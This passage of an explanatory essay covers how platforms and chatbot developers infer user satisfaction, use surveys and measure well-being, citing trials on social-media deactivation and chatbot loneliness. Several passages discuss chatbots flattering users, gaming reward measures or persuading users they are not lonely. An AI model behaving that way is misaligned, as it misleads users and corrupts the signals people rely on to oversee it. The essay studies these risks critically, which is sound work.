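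ImplicitRM assumes that a reaction means approval. It estimates how many silent users were satisfied, but it can't detect when someone copied an answer to show a friend how bad it was. If it were applied to angry replies, it would treat them as approval and estimate that many of the people who didn't reply also liked the post.

### A button that costs a little effort

A platform can also ask for less inference by giving users a clear way to object. In the example of the person who wants calm music while working, Shirali showed that a slightly annoying button makes it worthwhile to steer the algorithm even for users who look less far ahead. Let V be the value of the calm music, S the value of the distracting singer, c the nuisance of pressing the button, and ρ the time that calm music holds the listener divided by the time that the singer does. When other listeners' tastes favour the singer,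 the number of interactions a user must look ahead is more than

V/(V − S) without the button

(V − ρS + c)/(V − S) with it.

The button helps because the user can press it to object and still listen to some of the singer's songs, whereas without it they can object only by refusing her every time. If the singer keeps them listening twice as long as calm music does (ρ = 0.5), they can accept almost half of her songs, because at exactly half the algorithm would get the same listening time from either kind of music.

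The formula also shows that the more strongly an item hooks people, the less the button helps those who want to avoid it. With the earlier values (V = 10, S = 8 and c = 0.5), if the singer holds the listener ten times as long as calm music does (ρ = 0.1), the required foresight is 4.85 interactions, only slightly less than the 5 needed without the button.

In this model, users who don't look far enough ahead never press the button, even though they too would be better off with calm music. A platform that assumed they were satisfied because they didn't press it would misread the users least able to steer it. The analysis is theoretical, and it assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm understands their strategies perfectly. People who have pressed "not interested" without noticing any change have reason to doubt the second assumption, and may stop pressing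 it.

### Which sense of "good" these methods recover

Dislikes come closest to measuring felt valence, since people often press the button when they are irritated. Interaction-grounded learning can extend that information to skips and other ambiguous responses, but what it recovers depends on what users mean by a dislike. Someone who hides a game because they enjoy it too much is expressing endorsed value rather than how the game feels to play. Someone who finds war news distressing but wants the coverage may never dislike or hide it.

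The costly button is designed to recover endorsed value, because pressing it is a deliberate choice, but this works only for users with enough foresight. Return times also reflect endorsed value if people return because they have decided that a visit is worthwhile, rather than out of habit. ImplicitRM recovers whatever approval the observed reaction expresses. Copying an answer probably shows that the user wanted it when they read it, which is endorsed value only if they would still want it on reflection.

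None of these methods recovers welfare. The war-news reader loses sleep but comes back every night and hides none of the stories, so the platform has nothing it would recognise as a complaint. The workshop paper on interaction-grounded learning suggests checking inferred rewards against long-term outcomes such as subscription renewals. That would be a better test than counting clicks, but people can also renew a subscription that keeps them awake.

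## Asking users what they want to see

A platform can ask users whether their response to an item was good or bad instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Surveys let users say plainly that an item was unwelcome, even if they would never have pressed like or "not interested". But people answer few surveys, so platforms use the answers they get to train models that predict everyone else's.

### From a survey answer to a ranking score

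The platform first picks a small random share of viewings and asks each viewer one question about the item they have just seen. It then trains a model to predict the answers from what it knows about the viewer, the item and the viewer's behaviour. The model can estimate how any user would answer about any item, and the platform adds this estimate to the ranking score:

score = engagement terms + w × P(favourable answer).

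Surveys that select users at random have an advantage over buttons. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the engagement on a platform, and that people can game both engagement and controls such as reporting. A random survey also reaches quiet users, if they answer.

Suppose a million users each watch 50 videos a day, and the platform shows a survey after 1% of viewings. If 2% of people answer, the response rate on one platform that Google researchers studied, it collects 10,000 answers a day, and the average user answers once in 100 days. If each user loads the feed ten times a day and the software scores 1,000 candidate videos each time, those 10,000 answers have to support 10 billion predictions a day. The model can't learn a person's taste from so few of their own answers, so it has to learn which behaviour goes with favourable answers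 in general and apply that to each person.

Such predictions are rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still help when there are many videos to choose from. At that correlation, if predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the top 3% of videos by predicted answer will get actual ratings about 0.45 standard deviations above average.

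### YouTube's ratings and Google's satisfaction reward

YouTube added viewing time to its recommender in 2012, after noticing that people clicked on videos that turned out not to be what they wanted. Views immediately fell by 20%. In 2021, the company explained that viewing time was not enough either, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they regret. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts ratings for everyone, and YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

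Ratings also help YouTube interpret other behaviour. If someone shares even the videos they rate one or two stars, the system gives little weight to their shares. Developers who rely on behaviour alone have to assume which actions express approval, whereas a survey lets them test that assumption. Surveys can also reveal complaints that clicks don't show. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, the director reports that viewers used surveys to complain about seeing the same recommendation too often.

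Google researchers have also built predicted ratings into the reward of a reinforcement-learning recommender. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues proposed the method in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021) and published a later version as *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025). They tested the method on a large, unnamed commercial platform. In more than two million ratings from the platform, people who had finished the same proportion of an item often differed widely in satisfaction.

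Let p be the predicted chance that a user would rate an item four or five out of five. The reward is then

engagement × p if p is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one video would hold a user for 10 minutes and has p = 0.7, while another would hold them for 4 minutes and has p = 0.9. Multiplying minutes by p gives scores of 7 and 3.6, so without the threshold the recommender would choose the first video. With the threshold, the first video scores zero and the recommender chooses the second. When Christakopoulou and colleagues tried multiplication without the threshold, unsatisfying engagement fell but satisfying engagement did not significantly rise.

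Most of the ratings were high, so a model could have done fairly well by predicting that everyone was satisfied with everything. To prevent this, the researchers gave low ratings several times as much weight in training, then rescaled the predictions to match the real proportions.

The researchers compared the new reward with an engagement-only reward for over a month. Five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%. Dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals by 3.03%. The satisfaction model had not used dislikes or dismissals, so their decline is good evidence that it had learned something about displeasure beyond how people fill in surveys. The effects may be small partly because the researchers changed only one of the programs that propose candidates, while a separate model still chose the final list.

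### Meta's survey questions

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for Facebook's short videos. Each day Meta asks a random selection of users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A small model takes the main recommender's existing predictions as inputs and estimates the chance of a favourable answer. Meta gives videos with high estimates a modest boost and moves those with low estimates down.

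Meta's earlier rules were right 48.3% of the time when they classed a video as matching someone's interests, compared with 63.2% for the survey-trained model. The model also found 66.1% of the matching videos, while the rules found 45.4%. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Giving people more of what they say they want therefore doesn't have to reduce use. But a survey corrects valence-blindness only if its question is about valence, and Meta's question is about interest rather than whether the video was good for the viewer. Someone who can't stop arguing about immigration might truthfully answer that an infuriating video on the subject matches their interests very well.

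In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared Meta's question with two others. They collected between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries, then predicted whether each person would return to the platform the next day, with and without using that person's answer.

| Answer added to the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely the viewer is to return for more posts like this | 83.0% |
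| Whether the video was worth the viewer's time | 78.0% |
| How well the video matches the viewer's interests | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning helped. Some of its advantage may come from people knowing their own habits, since someone who opens the app every morning can expect to return whatever they thought of the video. The researchers controlled for 28 days of past activity, but that may not capture everything people know about themselves. Ranking requires answers that differ between videos, not just between people. When the researchers used predicted answers to boost and demote videos for 14 days, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%, but sessions per user rose by only 0.03%.

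People can also expect to return out of a habit they regret. The question about returning may therefore be the best of the three for a company that wants people back tomorrow, but it may not be the best for its users. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish longer-run value to users.

### The 2024 review and later evidence

When Cunningham and colleagues wrote their 2024 review, they knew of no clear public evidence that such surveys help a platform keep its users. For the review, they held a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven platforms, three universities and an institute. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about single items, and several reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Meta has since published some evidence, though only from its own tests. The workshop participants thought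 the benefit depends on the survey's wording, and the comparison by Bakhshi and colleagues supports this view.

The review also favours quality signals, which score an item itself regardless of who is viewing it, such as how informative it is or how much it resembles clickbait. Participants thought that ranking by quality often improves long-term retention, even if it reduces engagement at first. When Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. An A/B test lasting the usual week or two could have led both companies to the wrong decision.

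Most platforms report that at most a few per cent of their users use any feed control other than following accounts. Defaults have a large effect. According to a Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. Facebook still used the few presses of negative-feedback buttons it got to train a model that predicts dislikes. Ranking with this model increased "worth your time" survey answers by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

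The review found that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. The later six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues fits that pattern, with an effect of 0.03. Cunningham and colleagues considered item-level surveys and better quality scores the most promising near-term options.

### Feeds ranked by stated values

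A platform can also ask people once what they value, then have software judge every post by those values. This avoids the shortage of answers about single items. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used the same 19 values as the study of X by Epstein and colleagues. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supported each value. Each value also has a weight between −1 and 1 for each user, and the post's ranking score is

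score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉.

If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers took posts from each person's For You feed on X, ranked them by one of that person's top values, and showed the result beside X's ranking without labels. Participants picked out the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised feeds ranked by caring more often (89.7%) than feeds ranked by freedom to determine one's own actions (62.0%).

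In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed more than one did so 61.5% of the time. Among participants who could adjust all 19 sliders, the settings correlated with the values in their questionnaires at only 0.39 on average. Some of the difference may be noise, but people may also want a feed that doesn't simply mirror their values.

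This ranking doesn't depend on how people respond, so replying angrily to a post can't bring a user more posts like it. But engagement still affects the inputs, because every post had already passed through X's own selection. The scores also measure what a post supports, not how it makes people feel, so a post that defends tradition by insulting other people could still score highly for tradition. The experiments measured whether people recognised their feeds, not whether they preferred them or were better off with them.

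### Who answers, and what they are asked

People who answer surveys differ from people who don't. Suppose 60% of viewers liked a video, and 3% of them answer a survey about it, compared with 1% of the rest. Then 82% of the answers will be favourable. If the platform knew both response rates, it could correct the result by counting each unfavourable answer three times. But it can't calculate those rates without knowing how the viewers who didn't answer felt. It can only check whether response rates vary with things it knows about everyone, such as age, region and past activity.

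Bakhshi and colleagues weighted their survey answers to balance characteristics of this kind. The correction works if the people who answer resemble those in the same group who don't, and it fails if displeased users are less likely to answer than pleased ones of the same age and activity. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* and *USM* (2024) also address bias in survey data. A ranking only has to put the videos in the right order. If pleased viewers are three times as likely to answer for every video, all the ratings are too high but the best video still comes first. The order goes wrong when the bias differs between videos, for instance if people who dislike political videos complain and people who dislike cookery videos scroll on.

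Wording can change the answers too. Workshop participants often got significantly different answers when they asked whether a post makes someone angry and when they asked whether it would make people angry. They also struggled to get answers below four on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also search for a question that gives the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Testing several questions against the same outcome, as Bakhshi and colleagues did, at least shows what difference the choice of question makes.

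What people see beside an item can also influence their choice. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) had a language model rate comments from 0 to 10 using principles from positive psychology, the study of what helps people flourish. Participants chose between comments shown with a popularity score, this "expert score", both or neither. They chose the comment with the higher expert score 50.9% of the time when they saw only popularity scores, and 68.5% of the time when they saw both.

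Wu and Zhao propose expert scores as a complement to likes. The experiment shows that such a score can change what people choose, but it doesn't show that they already wanted more constructive comments, since some may have deferred to the expert label. If a platform displayed these scores and then asked people what they wanted to see, the answers would partly reflect the scores.

### When people's answers and behaviour disagree

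When asked what they want to see, people may answer according to who they would like to be rather than how they use the app. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied young Americans who engaged with low-quality news despite giving it little place in their ideal feed. They defined quality mainly by the source's reliability, not by asking participants.

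Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but they had not engaged with those sources significantly more.

The study doesn't show how common the gap is, because the researchers selected all 20 people in the final sample for showing it, and all were between 19 and 24. The test for a gap was also easy to meet. A person had to engage with a kind of low-quality news to which they had given no more than one coin, and even an equal split of ten coins among eight posts would give each only 1.25.

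Participants mostly blamed algorithms that put engagement ahead of quality. One recalled seeing many similar posts after liking a single conspiracy post. In interviews, each participant arranged up to 15 posts into an ideal feed for a fictional user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. These feeds were even less similar to a ranking by engagement than random orderings were, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top.

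The gap may exist because people react in haste to posts they don't value, as in the two-part model by Kleinberg and colleagues, or because they value those posts and are reluctant to admit it. Kim and colleagues used fictional users to reduce the pressure to look good. But people choosing for someone else may pick what that person ought to read, which could make the feeds more high-minded than the ones they would choose for themselves.

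Live tests give some evidence that survey answers aren't mostly a pose, since a feed based on posed answers should bore people. Likes rose in the tests by both Google and Meta, and engagement rose on Reels. These were modest adjustments to feeds that still relied heavily on engagement, so they don't show that people would enjoy a feed built entirely on their answers. There is also a case for giving the ideal self some influence, because someone who wants to read less gossip is stating a real preference, even if they click on gossip tonight.

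Stated preferences can also favour a person's own political side, as they did in the simulated timeline based on Twitter users' answers. The feeds in the study by Kim and colleagues were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, but the researchers had deliberately included posts from across the spectrum, and participants were choosing for someone else. The Twitter audit is stronger evidence because its participants rated posts from their own feeds.

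Users can also be sincerely satisfied by something false. YouTube notes that people may be very satisfied by videos claiming the Earth is flat. It says it lets ratings of accuracy and authority, based on human evaluators' judgements, override user satisfaction. This limits one harm of relying on stated preferences by giving the company's standards priority over its users' answers.

### Delayed questions for language models

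Chatbot developers could use surveys to find out whether users still approve of an answer once they have acted on it. In the earlier example of the business plan, the candid answer had a 30% chance of a thumbs-up and the flattering one a 70% chance. Suppose the developer asks six months later whether the advice helped, and 50% of users who got the candid answer say yes, compared with 20% of those who got the flattering one. If a delayed yes counts d times as much as a thumbs-up, the rewards are

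candid = 0.3 + 0.5d

flattering = 0.7 + 0.2d.

The candid answer wins only if d is above 4/3, so the delayed answer has to count for more than the immediate one.

Few users would reply, so the developer would need a model to predict the delayed replies, as platforms do for video ratings. The replies would also be about an older version of the chatbot by the time they arrived, whereas Cursor uses immediate responses. A predictor trained on old conversations could score the chatbot's new answers, but training on those scores would push the chatbot towards whatever the predictor overrated, as happened with one version of Meta's character chatbots.

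The right delay before asking users depends on how soon a mistake comes to light. A user might discover an invented booking the same evening but a hidden bug only weeks later. Some mistakes never become obvious. A person who drops a bad plan on a chatbot's advice doesn't see the failure they avoided, and may remember only that the chatbot was discouraging. Someone whose plan fails after a chatbot praised it may blame the market. A chatbot that keeps talking to the user in the meantime could also influence their answer, for instance by reminding them how helpful it has been.

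Bakhshi and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to other AI systems. But asking chatbot users whether they expect to return could reward sycophancy, because participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more inclined to return to a chatbot that took their side in a conflict. If users were asked what happened afterwards, such as whether they had settled the conflict, their answers would depend less on how much they liked the chatbot.

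Before using delayed questions as a reward, developers could also use them to check immediate ratings. They could ask a random sample of users about the same answers immediately and a month later, then compare the results by topic. If approval of medical or financial advice fell sharply while approval of recipes held steady, they would have reason to reduce the weight of the thumbs-up for the advice but not for the recipes.

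## Measuring effects on well-being

A person can be glad of every item they see and still be worse off after three months, like a reader of war news who wants the coverage but sleeps badly. Surveys about single videos or answers miss this because they only measure reactions to each item. Detecting it requires a survey of how people are doing overall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a user-level survey. These surveys come closer than any other signal to measuring welfare, but the responses arrive so late and vary so much that they are better suited to checking a system than training one.

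### What the questionnaires measure

| Measure | Typical question | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | How pleasant do you feel right now? | Whether a session raised or lowered mood | Anything slower than the session |
| Emotional state | How often in the past four weeks did you feel happy, depressed or anxious? | A lasting change in feeling | Brief changes |
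| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life as a whole? | The person's own overall judgement | Small effects, because health, work and family matter more |
| Loneliness | How often do you feel isolated? | Whether relationships feel sufficient | How much contact the person has |
| Social contact | How many friends or relatives do you hear from? | Whether the person is withdrawing | Whether the contact is any good |
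| Dependence | Would losing access distress you? | Attachment to the product | Whether the attachment does harm |

Momentary mood is felt valence, while the other measures are partial evidence about welfare. These measures can give conflicting results. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening instead of phoning a sister may feel less lonely but have less contact with people. A 2025 trial by OpenAI and MIT, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), therefore measured both loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and contact with people, on a scale from 0 to 5. Even together, these two measures may miss slow harms. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which proposes measures of flourishing as success criteria for AI, raises the concern that AI could erode people's social skills over years without this showing up in self-reported loneliness.

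### Why well-being is hard to train on

Training needs a reward for each post or answer, but a well-being questionnaire gives one score for a whole month. The company can't tell which items affected that score, just as it can't tell which ones made a user leave. A bad week at work can also change the score more than any feed does, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the score arrives.

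Averaging over many people reduces the noise, but small effects require enormous groups. Suppose researchers assign people at random to two groups of n and measure the difference in standard deviations (SD). The standard error of that difference, its typical variation by chance, is √(2/n). A result usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a study to reach that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Therefore

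d = 2.80 × √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 15.7/d².

| Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | 175 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,400 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,000 |

Asking the same people about their well-being before and after the experiment reduces the sample size needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves the required sample, to about 20,000 people per group for an effect of 0.02 SD.

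An average effect of 0.02 SD could matter, because it could consist of an effect of 0.2 SD on one user in ten and none on the rest. A company that knew in advance which users were vulnerable could test them separately, with only about 390 in each group.

Large platforms can run studies of the necessary size. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its new ranking, meant to promote "meaningful social interaction", with a group that had gone without the changes for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that the survey found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, a survey that large would usually detect an effect of 0.018 standard deviations or more.

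### Predicting the late outcome from early measures

A company that can't wait three months for each result may try to predict it from something it can measure in a week. Statisticians call this early measure a surrogate. Suppose that users whose first-week ratings are 1 SD higher tend to have well-being 0.3 SD higher after three months. If a new version of a chatbot raises first-week ratings by 0.2 SD, the predicted gain in well-being is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 SD. The company needs about 390 users per group to detect the change in ratings, compared with 4,400 to detect the change in well-being directly.

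This prediction assumes that whatever raises the ratings also raises well-being. If the two are linked only because people who are already doing well give higher ratings, raising the ratings won't improve anyone's well-being. Correlations in existing data are a poor guide to which is true. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared standard non-experimental estimates with the results of its own experiment and found that the estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions.

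The new version may also affect people in ways that their ratings don't reflect. If it keeps users up late, and the lost sleep lowers their well-being by 0.08 SD, the total effect is 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02 SD, although the surrogate predicts a gain. Training on the surrogate makes such failures more likely. Ratings may have predicted well-being because users rated useful answers highly, but a model trained to raise ratings may do so by flattering users.

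Some participants in the workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues favoured surveys about a whole session as a compromise between asking users about individual items and asking about their lives overall. A session survey could detect regret at having stayed too long, which questions about individual videos would miss, but it would come too early to detect months of poor sleep.

### Deactivating Facebook and Instagram

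Allcott and colleagues ran the largest experiments on giving up social media, as part of the collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

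Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested. On average, the effects were equivalent to 3.8% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook and Instagram effects were about 22% and 15% as large as the effect of the average psychological intervention, such as a course of therapy or mindfulness.

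These are the effects of replacing one app mainly with others. People who left Instagram spent about 20 fewer minutes a day on it and gave all of that time to other apps. People who left Facebook freed up 37 minutes a day and spent all but 9 of them on other apps. The gains therefore came mostly from whatever made Facebook and Instagram worse than the alternatives. The experiments removed the whole product, so they can't show how much of the harm came from ranking. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and others might react differently.

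The Facebook result also shows why nobody can measure a single post's effect on well-being. If the average participant would have seen 2,000 posts in that time, and the effects of posts add up, then the average post lowered well-being by 0.00003 SD. An experiment that added or removed one post would need more than 17 billion people in each group to detect that effect.

### Chatbots and loneliness

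*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in which OpenAI and MIT researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used the chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

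Participants who talked for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than others who had started with similar scores. But they chose how long to talk, and someone whose month is going badly may talk more. Voice users were less lonely than text users who had spent the same amount of time, but the engaging voice led people to talk for longer (6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text). Comparing only people with equal times therefore undoes part of the random assignment.

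In the summer of 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They randomly assigned half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other half for one day. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group, whose members also met more people in person. Emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

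Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. If that explains the result, the harm wouldn't appear in any chat log. For example, ChatGPT may have given someone an excellent recipe, so the person never called a parent to ask for one. A reward for individual answers can't measure the loss of that call, even if it distinguishes good answers from bad ones perfectly.

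The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. Repeated surveys made their estimates more precise, but small studies that find a significant effect tend to overstate its size. Participants also knew which group they were in. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others. The researchers corrected for the missing answers, but the correction relies on being able to predict those answers from the data they had.

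The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports experiments in which chatbots designed for companionship relieved loneliness temporarily, about as well as a conversation with a stranger. In another study, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower well-being through less contact with people, but it was not a randomised trial.

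A chatbot built to improve well-being may do better. The review describes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness companion had better emotional and general well-being than students without it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, the app that gave no manipulative replies to users' goodbyes, among US students. The app's chatbot leads users from conversation into short exercises based on well-being research.

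### When people like a chatbot more than it helps them

Developers usually train chatbots on reactions to single conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such reactions last. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, altered the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with briefly every weekday for four weeks.

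After the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, as participants had come to like the warm versions slightly less and the cold ones more. Yet the warm versions made people sadder at the end of conversations, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew faster over the month than it did with the cold versions. People who used the warm versions also became more interested in having an AI companion in future.

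Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking. The evidence is only suggestive, because sadness at losing something isn't quite the same as being drawn to it, and much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers also classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Both trends are noisy, so some people would fall into that group by chance, and the difference between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

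The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimated effects were 0.00 SD on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial rules out large effects but not an effect of 0.02 SD. Using first-day ratings as a surrogate would have greatly overstated even how much people liked the warm versions a month later.

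Early ratings can also favor a chatbot that has worse effects later. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People found conversations with the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than those with the neutral one and felt better afterwards. But they rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. The two groups did not differ in general mood or time spent with other people.

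The social-satisfaction measure was exploratory, and the conversation topics deliberately involved questionable decisions, where flattery is most likely to do harm. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so letting users choose a style would not protect most of them. They said it understood them best, but did not say it gave the most useful advice.

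People who follow advice don't necessarily benefit from it either. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, yet their well-being was no better than the control group's. A reward for advice that people follow would have counted most of the advice conversations as successes. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

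### What companies say they optimise for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and cares more about whether users leave "having done what you came for". It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. However, participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues had been returning to a product that may have made them lonelier. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but the page gives no measure or result. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

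*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, says that Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We go back to such a person because they improve our lives, not because we feel compelled to. This standard is close to endorsed value and welfare as defined earlier, and it doesn't treat a return visit as good in itself.

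Outsiders can test whether a chatbot behaves as these documents describe, for instance by saying goodbye to it and reading the reply. Neither document shows how much weight each reward has in training or what result would stop a release. Business pressures can also change a company's aims. In February 2026 the trade publication Communicate reported that OpenAI was testing advertisements on its free and entry-level plans. OpenAI said advertising did not influence answers and it put user trust ahead of revenue, but Zoë Hitzig, a former researcher there, warned of strong commercial incentives.

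Researchers can measure the effect of a whole product without the company's help, as Zhao and colleagues did with a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. But only the company can randomly assign its users to different versions of the real product. One way to make such tests credible is to follow the collaboration with Meta, in which the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

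### Scoring replies instead of people

A benchmark avoids the wait by sending a chatbot a fixed set of messages and having people or another model score its replies. For a benchmark of respect for users' well-being, developers need to check that the scores match human judgement and, which is much harder, that chatbots with better scores have better effects on people.

Luettgau and colleagues trained an automated grader to detect harmful advice, using ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. It distinguished safe from harmful replies with 96% accuracy, but picked the right level on a five-point harm scale only 70% of the time. After reviewing the replies it had flagged in the trial, the researchers judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o's replies might have been harmful. The chatbot would therefore have done well on a test of safe advice, although its advice brought no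 lasting gain in well-being.

Kirk and colleagues connected scores for behaviour with effects on people. GPT-4.1 rated 100 models on a scale of 1 to 10 for how relationship-seeking their replies were. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year among models released from 2023 to 2025. In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that the five altered versions of Llama differed as intended.

The four-week trial showed that such scores need careful interpretation. Attachment was greatest with a moderately warm version and lower with the warmest, which people found off-putting. A benchmark that deducted points for warmth would rank the warmest version last, even though the moderate one created more attachment. The typical model released in 2025 was closer to the moderate version than to either extreme. None of the versions measurably changed emotional or social health, so the trial supports using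 the score to predict attachment but not well-being.

Benchmarks also tend to use short exchanges with imaginary users. Ibrahim and colleagues call for evaluations of sustained interaction, since people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks. A test of single replies would also not detect that users make fewer phone calls.

### Objections to well-being targets

One objection is that a company shouldn't decide what is good for its users. A feed optimised for mood might hide war news from a reader who believes citizens should follow it. Defenders can reply that a company that ranks by engagement already makes choices for people, using a goal they never picked. This reply is persuasive against the idea that engagement is neutral, but it doesn't justify overriding what someone has asked for. A company can respect the reader's choice without making the feed harder to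 put down. It can also let users set the goal themselves, such as a limit on late-night reading.

People also disagree about what well-being is. The trial by Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI had no benefit for pleasant feeling but did benefit close relationships, so whether it improved well-being depends on the definition. Combining several measures into a single score would hide this disagreement in the choice of weights, while reporting them separately lets people see the trade-off. A company can treat worse sleep, more depression or unwanted dependence as a warning without having a complete theory of well-being.

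The most serious objection to training on these measures is that a chatbot could game them. A chatbot rewarded for lower loneliness scores could learn to help people make friends, but it might more easily learn to act as a friend itself or to persuade users that they aren't lonely. A company's average score can also improve because unhappy users leave, just as the average number of messages can rise when light users leave. Surveying everyone the company originally assigned to each version, including those who have left, corrects the average, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from influencing how the remaining users answer.

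### As a training reward or a check before release

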